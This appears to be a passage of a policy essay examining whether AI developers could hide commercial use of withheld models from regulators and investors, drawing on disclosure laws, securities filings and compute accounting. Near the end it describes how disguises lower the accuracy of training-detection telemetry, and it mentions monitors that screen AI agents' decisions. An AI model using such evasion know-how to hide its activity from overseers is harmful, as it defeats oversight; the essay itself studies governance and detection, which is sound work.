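Developers sell their models to companies that build applications, and increasingly sell applications of their own. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) attributes this, much as Kantrowitz does, to the falling price of access to similar models, and also to developers' need to pay for ever more expensive data centres. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a programming tool that competed directly with one of its best customers, Cursor, a coding application built largely on Anthropic's models. A year later Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell sharply.

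Suppliers commonly compete with their own customers, and this is often good for buyers. Amazon, for example, competes with the merchants on its site. But a supplier can give itself advantages that its customers can't match, and the simplest is early access. If a developer's own application team receives a new model in July and everyone else receives it in September, the team can redesign its product around the model and launch on the day outsiders start building.

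A supplier can also use prices to undercut the applications that buy from it. OpenAI sells Astra from $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an independent application pays OpenAI $6 for a programming job that takes 400,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. If running the model for that job costs OpenAI only $2, OpenAI's own application can charge $5 and keep $3, while the independent one would lose $1 by matching that price. The customer may benefit, because a company that makes its own components can often sell the finished product for less, but the independent application may still go out of business.

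Control over distribution works similarly. Sottiaux told the interviewer that OpenAI would share revenue with the makers of popular plug-ins for ChatGPT, which has about 1.2 billion users, and would stop recommending plug-ins that weren't good enough. 董 reports that OpenAI will judge plug-ins by their user retention, success and quality. That is a sensible way to run a store, but it also lets a company that may sell a competing service decide which plug-ins are good enough.

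The most direct method is to cut off a customer's access. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings warns that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could use such terms against any application maker that threatened their interests. The OpenAI and Google terms it quotes are narrower and forbid developing competing models.

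Anthropic has cut off other companies' access to its models several times. In 2025 it withdrew them from Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings points out that Anthropic was also about to sell Claude Code to the same programmers. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

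Musk's SpaceX, which already owned xAI, bought Cursor in 2026, and OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI cited its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. Anthropic raised Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day.

Both accounts may be true, since one gives the reason for the decision and the other describes its effect. An outsider can't rule out a further motive, because OpenAI's Codex competes with Cursor, and Cursor's new owner trains models that compete with OpenAI's. But OpenAI let Cognition offer Astra on launch day, even though Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also competes with Codex. Cognition had already run Astra on its internal tests by then, so it probably had the model early. This slightly supports OpenAI's explanation, because a company trying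 to keep its models from every rival coding tool would have treated Cognition differently. OpenAI's internal messages about the decision would be much stronger evidence.

Cutting off a customer's access to a model has limited effect while the customer can go elsewhere. Brookings notes that the leading models improved at coding at about the same time, so a company that loses one can switch to another, or to a cheap Chinese model it can run itself. The danger is greater if all the leading suppliers move into the same market together. Brookings cites an estimate that three companies had almost 90% of the business market for models at the end of 2025.

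These disputes all concerned models already on sale, and they became public because somebody lost something and complained. A developer that reserves a withheld model for its own applications, like the supplier in the earlier bookkeeping example, can leave every customer's contract, price and service unchanged, so the customers would have nothing to complain about.

### What a company's outward behaviour can reveal

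An outsider might still notice if a developer's application performed far better than every independent one when all of them claimed to use the same public model. A stronger hidden model could explain the gap, but so could better engineering. Liberty argues that a model's advantage depends on how well an organization uses it, and that a company that has integrated a slightly weaker model into its work may get more from it than a slower company gets from a stronger one.

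A sudden rush of new products is also hard to trace to a withheld model. OpenAI's Japanese-language recap, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), describes the event as the company's largest DevDay yet, with more than 20 announcements. Sottiaux's post links some of them to Astra. Without that post, an observer could have credited extra staff, more computing power or the habit of saving up launches for a conference. At Anthropic, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a rewrite of one of the company's desktop applications that ran for more than two weeks and involved thousands of AI agents. Liberty assumed that the agents ran on Anthropic's best-known models, then admitted that they could have run on something unreleased.

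Recruitment is even easier to misread. More than 120 founders of companies backed by the start-up programme Y Combinator work at OpenAI, according to 董. OpenAI launches many ordinary products, and founders are good at designing and launching those, so the number is weak evidence that it is secretly building companies. Former traders are also common at AI developers, which value the same mathematical and programming skills as trading firms. A job advertisement for someone to manage the risk of a live trading portfolio would be stronger evidence of secret trading, because few other jobs at a software company involve that work.

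Acquisitions are hard to hide when the seller has investors and employees, as Coefficient Bio did. They show what the buyer can now do, but not what it plans to do. Companies make most acquisitions to hire a team or please a group of customers.

Patents reveal more detail, but patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and by then a developer with a six-month lead has lost it. Applicants name human inventors and normally have no reason to mention which AI model helped them. A developer may also file patents to protect itself from lawsuits, with no plan to sell anything. Nobody who had found a profitable trading strategy would want to publish it.

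Company registers can show that a developer has formed a subsidiary and, in some countries, who controls it. But large companies routinely form subsidiaries to rent an office, employ people abroad or own a data centre. Britain publishes the names of people who control more than a quarter of a company, but Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, doesn't publish owners' names. A trading operation could consist of a few people, a brokerage account and a company with a meaningless name, with no need for customers, patents or product launches.

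Changes in access terms are public and precisely dated, so they are easy to study. An unexplained delay for outside developers, or a new ban on some profitable use, might mean that the supplier wants that use for itself, but governments and security concerns cause many such changes. In June 2026, following an American export order, Anthropic withdrew its Fable model outside the United States for about three weeks. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai began requiring a security review before the largest hosting companies could sell its new flagship model, although anyone could download it. A restriction is more suspicious if the supplier soon launches its own product for the forbidden use, but the supplier may have planned both for the same safety reason.

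An analyst who finds several of these traces can easily become too confident by treating them as independent. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% suspicion that a developer is secretly building drug companies, then finds a biotech acquisition, a group of newly hired chemists, a new subsidiary and a patent application. If each were three times as likely with a secret programme as without one, and if the four were independent, the probability would rise to 81%. But all four could come from one transaction, in which a developer that has openly decided to sell software to drug makers buys a start-up along with its chemists, subsidiary and patent application. The analyst would then have only one clue, and the probability would be about 14%.

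## What developers must report and what they volunteer

A developer's hires and subsidiaries reveal little about how it uses a withheld model, so an outsider may learn more from the company's written disclosures. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to submit reports. American securities law requires reports from any developer that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Developers also voluntarily publish figures about their internal work.

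An invented example helps compare these reports. A developer's twelve-person desk in San Francisco trades shares with the company's own money, using a withheld model to choose the trades. The desk makes $1 billion a year, the profit the former trader in the LessWrong discussion thought possible. It obeys the trading rules, and the company has told no outsiders about it.

### The safety laws

The table gives the main duties of the largest developers. It draws partly on comparisons by Kwon and Casper and Charnock and colleagues.

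| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies, if they operate in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 operations |
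| Internal use | Covered, for catastrophic risk | Covered, for catastrophic risk | Probably covered, with unclear limits |
| Regular reports | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Similar quarterly summary, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Model Report to the EU's AI Office when a model goes on the market, with later updates |
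| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each released model | A safety framework, and a report on each released model | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |

Legislators wrote all three laws to prevent disasters, which limits what a developer must report about its own use of a model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

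The trading desk doesn't fit this definition, because its $1 billion comes from thousands of trades over a year, and profiting from a trade isn't theft. But if the model, unsupervised, spread false news about a company and sold the company's shares to investors who lost $1.5 billion in one afternoon, that might count as theft by false pretense, which the act includes. The developer would then have to report the fraud, but not its ordinary trading.

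SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but a developer that falsely denied having a trading desk would probably not break this rule. The confidential summaries wouldn't help a journalist either, because California exempts them from its public-records law.

New York's act would give the same result. Its summaries will go to the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers, whose staff might recognise a trading operation faster than emergency planners would. But the summaries concern catastrophic risk, so a developer would have no reason to describe the desk in them.

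The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring developers to disclose that they trade with a withheld model. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do must write a Model Report that describes "how the model has been used and is expected to be used" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). If a developer traded with a model from March to June and released it in July, an honest developer would arguably mention the trading in its report. But the AI Office would learn of it only in July, after the exclusive use had ended, and the public might never find out. Charnock and colleagues add that the code doesn't specify what information about internal use to give, so a phrase such as "financial analysis" might be enough.

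A model that never goes on the market may not need a Model Report at all. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper interpret as covering many internal systems. But the main document for those systems is the company's general safety framework, which describes procedures and needn't list every use. The act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes in some cases, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a withheld model is covered, and a San Francisco desk trading on American exchanges might be outside the EU's jurisdiction.

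### Gaps within the safety laws

Kwon and Casper find that the laws can miss internal use even where a disaster is possible. Both state laws refer to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, without defining the word, so a company could decide that a model used by one small team doesn't qualify. California has no register of the developers it covers. New York will have one, but it will list companies and not their internal models.

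The laws are also written as if models change in distinct steps, as products do. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so engineers can retrain it whenever they like. If they retrain it weekly, a January summary may be out of date well before the next one in April. The EU requires a new assessment after a "material" change, but the developer decides which changes are material.

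The remaining gap Kwon and Casper identify is the lack of independent information. California and New York will receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither state's law sets up a way to verify what a developer writes. SB 53 does give some employees legal protection if they report dangers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let federal regulators demand code, data and a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But its penalties would apply only when a developer releases a system, and regulators would first have to know which company to ask.

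### A longer list of questions

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers answer a set of questions about internally deployed models, either when something significant changes or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The questions fall into four categories:

- Capabilities: how the internal models differ from the public ones, how well they do on tests of AI research, and what share of internal inference they use.
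- Usage: what tasks they perform, how long they work without human direction, and how often an expert reviews their changes to the training process.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors them, and whether anyone has tried to get around the monitoring.
- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it reviews its rules.

The answers about usage would help outsiders judge how bad an accident could be. A model that writes training data for its successor could pass on a hidden fault, while one that summarises meetings probably couldn't. If a company revealed that its models work for days without human direction, a regulator could ask how staff would notice a mistake. A developer with careful procedures would also get credit for them.

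Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing usage could reveal a company's working methods and show competitors a use they hadn't thought of. News that models work with little supervision could also bring unwelcome attention from the public or regulators. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general summary and giving details in confidence to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that a regulator might still object to what it reads, but argue that a developer is better off finding a bad practice early.

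These risks are harder to manage for a trading desk because even one sentence in a confidential report could lead a financial regulator to investigate. A general public summary could also hide the desk completely, for example under "business operations".

The paper covers only models that do privileged work, so it would leave out a model used only for trading. If that model also wrote research code, the developer would have to answer the question about the model's tasks, but the paper's suggested answers are all kinds of technical work. None of the four questions the paper would put first concerns commercial use.

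The question about forbidden uses may be more helpful. A company could state that no employee, affiliate or owner may use a withheld model to trade or to run an outside business. This wouldn't prove that everyone obeys, but running the trading desk would then breach a published rule, and the company's lawyers would have to approve the wording. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in such reports, but acknowledge that outsiders can't easily confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

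### What investors are entitled to know

Securities filings are a more natural place to look for evidence of a trading desk because they cover how a company makes money. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus for investors. Once listed, the company files annual and quarterly reports, and shorter notices of important events. A private developer does not have to publish any of these.

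The prospectus must describe the company's business and the main risks of investing in it. The accounts must give separate results for each large segment (a part of the business whose performance top management regularly reviews). The company must also disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 with its directors, senior executives, holders of more than 5% of its voting shares, and their close relatives.

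The last rule could reveal a variation on the example in which the desk belongs to a private fund owned by the developer's chief executive, and the developer lets the fund use the withheld model for free. The fund's profits would never appear in the developer's accounts. But the chief executive would have a personal interest in the arrangement, and the access would almost certainly be worth more than $120,000, so the developer would have to disclose the arrangement. The rule wouldn't cover free access for an unrelated fund, or for an investor whose shares carry no votes.

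Most of the other duties depend on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A company can be liable for leaving a required material fact out of its registration statement, but afterwards it has more freedom to stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the court held that silence alone doesn't violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A listed developer that told investors all its income came from customers, when a tenth came from trading, would be at greater legal risk than if it had said nothing.

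### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes an AI developer's business at length, in public and under legal liability. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November, after the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That comes to about $93.5 billion.

The filing is fairly open about one kind of internal use. According to Infobae's report on the prospectus, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude also helps run experiments, produce training data, test models and audit their safety. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop", because each model helps build the next, and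 says it reduces the computing power needed to train and run models.

Investors can learn from Anthropic's filings that its internal use of Claude matters a great deal to its competitive position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the original filing, describes closing the loop as the core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing on 2 November added a warning that the company "may imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

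The figures are much less precise than they look. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't say how much of the code goes into use without human editing, or define a contribution, which could be one line of code or a large set of changes. Claude is also the name of a family of models, including withheld ones, so an investor can't tell from the 90% figure whether a withheld model wrote most of the code or almost none of it. A figure about code also doesn't show what the finance, sales or investment staff do with the same models.

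Several of Anthropic's operating figures come from its own systems, and the company states that third parties have not independently verified them. The SEC doesn't verify them either. The cover of the prospectus carries a standard notice that the commission has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. Investors rely mainly on auditors, who check the financial statements, and on the threat of lawsuits.

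Some readers also claimed that Anthropic was hiding its results for July to September, because the first version of the filing left them out. Mowshowitz thought that 26 days was too little time to prepare accounts of the required standard, and predicted that the results would appear in the next amendment, which they did one week later. The quarter included an operating loss of $567 million, so the company may have been glad of the delay, but the omission was consistent with a lack of time.

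The related-party section has a more lasting limit, because the rules define related parties by voting shares. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and major suppliers to it, but their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's largest relationships therefore fall outside the related-party section, though they appear elsewhere in the prospectus. If Anthropic gave such an investor early access to a withheld model, the related-party section wouldn't show it.

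The comparison also shows that the companies Anthropic deals with often don't name it in their filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships and found that both parties named each other in only four. In eight, only Anthropic's prospectus named the other party. In another four, only the other company's filings named Anthropic, and in two, neither side named the other. Akamai, which runs computing networks, disclosed a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention by name. These omissions aren't evidence of wrongdoing, since the rules don't always require a company to give names. An investor who wants to know whom a developer deals with has to read both sides' filings, and may still miss some relationships.

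### How $1 billion can be immaterial

Whether an amount is material depends on the size of the company. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the Akamai contract is worth about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's revenue, and Akamai told investors that it was "no longer immaterial". Google's contract with Anthropic is worth about $16.5 billion a year, but that is only about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. In its filings, Alphabet refers to Anthropic as "a private company". On the same figures, a trading desk that made $1 billion a year would add about 0.25% to Alphabet's revenue.

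The invented desk's profits could easily go unnoticed in the accounts of a smaller company such as Anthropic. Anthropic has not been found to run such a desk, and its figures are used here only for scale. Its revenue was about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to results reported by Rijo. The desk would make $750 million in nine months, or 2.3% of that revenue. A company normally has to report a part of its business separately only if that part reaches 10% of revenue, profit or assets.

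The trading profits could easily pass for other income. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. At 4% interest, that would earn $5.2 billion a year. Another $1 billion from trading would make the return look like 4.8%, which an investor might credit to a good treasurer. Uncertain valuations could hide far more. At the end of September, Amazon valued its convertible notes, which are loans that can be turned into shares, at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion difference is more than 15 years of the desk's profits at $1 billion a year.

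The 10% rule is stricter than it first appears, however, when a company makes little money overall. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.26 billion over the nine months. If that total had included $750 million of profit from a trading desk, the rest of the company would have lost about $2.01 billion. Under the profit test, a segment is large enough to report if its profit is at least a tenth of that loss, or $201 million, so the desk would easily qualify.

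A company could still avoid reporting the desk separately by not treating it as a segment. The rule applies only if the chief executive, or whoever allocates the company's resources, regularly reviews the desk's results. If the chief executive saw the desk's profits only as part of a single figure for returns on cash, there might be no segment to report. A company might organise itself this way to hide the desk, or just because the desk is small.

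Materiality also depends on more than percentages. Under 1999 SEC staff guidance, a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an unlawful transaction. A hidden trading desk might matter to investors because customers would leave if they found out. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to disclose a desk even if its profits were far too small to affect the share price. But the company makes that judgement in private, and outsiders normally learn of it only if somebody sues or the SEC investigates.

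### Figures that nobody requires

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published more about their internal use than the law requires. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its researchers used 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, according to figures that Liberty reproduces. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay.

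Like OpenAI's counts of code and experiments, these figures don't directly measure progress. The dollar figure also needs care because a withheld model may have no public price, and anyone valuing its use at customers' prices would then have to choose one.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with measures of its staff's use of agents, researchers' opinions of them, and the output of code and experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. Publishing the failures makes OpenAI's account somewhat more believable.

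Udinmwen also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, nearly 40 times the September median. A trading desk would therefore be hard to spot by looking for heavy users, because in the company's records the whole desk might look like one such researcher. If it used $23,000 of inference every day of the year, the total would be about $8.4 million, less than 1% of its profits.

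OpenAI's September account says that researchers' use of agents is growing faster than that of other teams, so OpenAI evidently keeps figures for each team. A regulator with the power to do so could ask for the full breakdown, including finance and any affiliates. The breakdown would help only if the company listed the desk under its own name instead of labelling it as research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains more fully how the company produced its numbers. The best-known is an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

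According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the estimate from about 15,000 tasks sampled from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and models carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each one was.

A model that rates work by models in its own family could be too generous, or could mistake a confident message on Slack for a finished job. Anthropic also had reason to want a high number to impress investors a few weeks before the share offering, and a low one to reassure people who worry about AI that builds AI. The method is detailed enough for somebody else to repeat. Outside researchers could rate a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing Claude's answers. If the true share were 26%, their result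 would usually fall between 20% and 32%, which is precise enough to expose a badly inflated figure if the original 15,000 tasks were a fair sample.

Anthropic published figures on its monitoring too. In August an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most serious. Both systems screen for dangerous behaviour by the agents. An employee with permission to use a withheld model could ask it to value a drug company's shares, and the request would not obviously trigger either system. The transcripts could still be valuable evidence if the company kept them and an investigator knew what to search for.

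Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and monitor figures such as the 26%. This would be a much better check than another public statement from the company. But confirming the 26% would not show whether the company was using a model for trading, because Anthropic sampled only tasks in AI research and development. To look for hidden commercial use, the evaluators would need a sample drawn from everything that staff and affiliates do with the models. They would also need to know whether the records they received accounted for all of the company's computing power.

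## Whether computing records can reveal hidden use

Any use of a withheld model takes time on AI chips. A developer can leave a trading desk out of its reports, but the desk's model still needs chips and electricity, which other companies usually supply. In a procedure called compute accounting, an investigator could add up the chip time the developer had, subtract each use it declares, and ask about the remainder, much as an auditor does with cash.

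### Where a developer's chip-hours go

A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. In any period, a developer's chip-hours divide into five uses:

available chip-hours = training + experiments + customer inference + internal inference + idle time

Training here means the final run that produces a model. Experiments are the smaller runs and tests that researchers use to plan the final run. Internal inference is any use of finished models by staff and affiliates, so it would include most hidden commercial use.

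A developer with 500,000 chips has 360 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the five uses have to add up to that total. The developer could hide a trading desk from someone who checks the sum by understating its chip count or overstating another use. It could also truthfully report the desk's computing as internal inference without saying what the inference was for.

Four kinds of organisation hold evidence about these quantities.

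| | Developer | Cloud provider | Chip seller | Power utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available chip-hours | Inventory and rental contracts | Bills for chips and hours | Chips sold, but not always who uses them | Upper limit from the size of the connection |
| Training | Job records | Patterns of chip activity | Nothing | Sometimes a regular rise and fall in power |
| Experiments | Job records | Less distinctive patterns | Nothing | Nothing reliable |
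| Customer inference | Customers' bills and request logs | Chip activity and network traffic | Nothing | Nothing reliable |
| Internal inference | Staff access logs | Much the same as for customers | Nothing | Nothing reliable |
| Idle time | Scheduling records | Chip activity and power use | Nothing | Periods of low power |

The developer has the best records of every quantity, but it is also the company under investigation. A cloud provider's bills are the best independent check on total computing use, because the provider loses money if it counts too few hours and its customer complains if it counts too many.

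Electricity use is a much rougher guide. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's demands on power networks, puts a data centre's idle power at 20% to 25% of its maximum. If a monthly bill shows average power use at 60% of the maximum, half the chips may have run at full power while the rest sat idle, or all may have run at a moderate load.

Chip-hours are also an imprecise measure of work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip may run at anything from below 1% to about 90% of its top speed, depending on the task and the software. Suppose a developer reports that it took 100,000 chips to serve its customers, but better programming had cut the number needed to 98,750. The developer could use the other 1,250 for anything, and the customers' bills would look the same.

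### What outsiders know about developers' capacity

Published estimates give a rough idea of how developers divide their computing. Using figures from The Information, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. The $2.7 billion is based on a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. If the true margin was 39%, serving customers would have cost $45 million more. Neither estimate separates out the computing used by Anthropic's own staff.

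In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and that Anthropic had 1.4, according to a memo described by Quartz (2026). OpenAI wanted to portray its rival as short of computing, so its figure for Anthropic needs some caution. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's computing spending that year, which would have paid for less than 0.6 gigawatts if a gigawatt costs $12 billion a year. Both could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips in the autumn, because it would have paid for them for only part of the year.

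*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company's computing costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier. That is average growth of nearly 0.4% a day, so an auditor would need to know when each chip entered service.

Estimates are even less certain for a developer inside a larger company. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Epoch AI counts the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them, and expresses their capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

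Sales through other companies' clouds also make developers' computing totals harder to compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so similar arrangements add to one company's computing total but not to the other's.

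Research computing is probably the easiest place to hide a few chip-hours. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier developers spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work. An outsider can compare a final training run with the model it produced, but many experiments fail and leave nothing to compare. A developer could therefore disguise a trading desk's chip-hours by recording them as failed experiments.

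### How large a hidden use would have to be

The following example is illustrative. A developer has a one-gigawatt fleet of 500,000 chips, which costs $12 billion a year. It also has a secret trading group of 200 people, who each use $600 of inference a day, about the same as OpenAI's median researcher in the figures that Liberty reproduced. Over 250 working days, the group uses:

200 × $600 × 250 = $30 million

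The group's computing use is 0.25% of the fleet's cost, equivalent to 1,250 chips. An audit accurate to within 5% could be off by $600 million in either direction, so it would not detect the group.

The group's computing use would have to be 20 times as large to reach the audit's margin of error. That would take 4,000 people using $600 a day each, or the same 200 people using $12,000 a day each. The second case is conceivable, since some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 a day, and 200 traders who did the same would take up 9.6% of the fleet. But a desk can make a great deal of money with far less computing. The twelve-person desk imagined earlier, which earned $1 billion a year, would use about 0.05% of this fleet even if the whole desk together used $23,000 a day.

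These percentages are too high because $600 is what a customer would pay for the inference, not what it costs the developer. At the 40% margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, the developer would spend $360. The group's share would then be 0.15%, and it would need about 6,700 people to reach 5%. Parekh reports that by the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending only 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, including for research, so the cost is probably lower now.

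A more careful auditor would still struggle, because errors in measuring the total and the other uses carry over into the estimate of internal inference. Suppose 10% of the fleet's chip-hours go to training, 40% to experiments, 35% to customers and 5% to internal inference, and 10% are idle. The auditor knows the total to within 1% and can measure every use except internal inference to within 5% of its own size. If these errors are independent, subtracting the other uses from the total gives an estimate for internal inference of 5% of the fleet's chip-hours, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. That uncertainty is worth about $350 million a year, nearly 12 times the cost of the trading group at customers' prices.

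An auditor would need to account for the whole fleet to within about 0.1% to notice the group this way. In a fleet that grows by 0.4% a day, recording the date when new chips started work wrong by one day could cause an error larger than the group's share.

Compute accounting could expose a hidden use that takes more computing. If the same developer ran simulations for an undisclosed drug company on 50,000 chips day and night, the simulations would occupy 10% of its fleet, and an audit accurate to 5% should detect the unexplained use. Trading is harder to detect because it can earn a lot of money with few chips.

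### What cloud providers could report

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers somewhat as they use banks, which verify customers' identities and keep records that help expose money laundering. A provider would establish who the customer is and, where necessary, who ultimately controls it, then record how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

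The provider can estimate the customer's total compute from those records by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the rental time and an assumed rate of use. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a model that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk, but the customer could equally use the compute for inference. The provider would therefore ask large customers what they were doing, compare their answers with chip and network activity, and investigate any mismatch.

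Providers already collect most of this information to bill customers and maintain their machines. Heim and colleagues consider the billing data very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. But providers don't normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they can't see which model is running or what the requests are about.

A developer could try to evade the scheme by spreading its work among several providers, so a regulator would have to combine all the providers' reports. This would be fairly easy to start for Anthropic, because its prospectus lists its computing partners and the sums it has committed to each, which total about $800 billion by Parekh's account. A regulator with the necessary powers could ask every partner how many chip-hours Anthropic used each month.

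Computing records would give a good estimate of the available chip-hours but a poor estimate of how many went to each use. When Anthropic announced a larger agreement with Amazon in 2026, it said it was using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". Amazon can count those chips, but its bills don't show which were used for customers and which for Anthropic's staff.

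Reporting also works less well when the computing provider isn't independent of the developer. Google DeepMind, for example, gets its computing from Google. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply themselves, but the company keeping the records would then have the same owner as the developer under investigation. Amazon and Google might also hesitate to report on Anthropic because both have invested in it.

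### Telling training from inference

Training repeats a cycle thousands of times. The chips run data through the model, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and then update the weights. Inference needs only the first step. A large training run also keeps thousands of chips working together at a steady rate, with little traffic to the outside world, while the inference workload rises and falls with users' requests.

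Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads in a research dataset with 95% accuracy. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 jobs a month would mislabel 500. They warn that real data centres are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since reported better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which measure quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. By reading the counters once a second, they identified training with about 98% accuracy, without access to code, weights or data. The detection rate fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. The operator's own software reads these counters, so a dishonest operator could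 report false values.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When they hid small training updates among long stretches of inference, detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer that evaded detection would still train more slowly.

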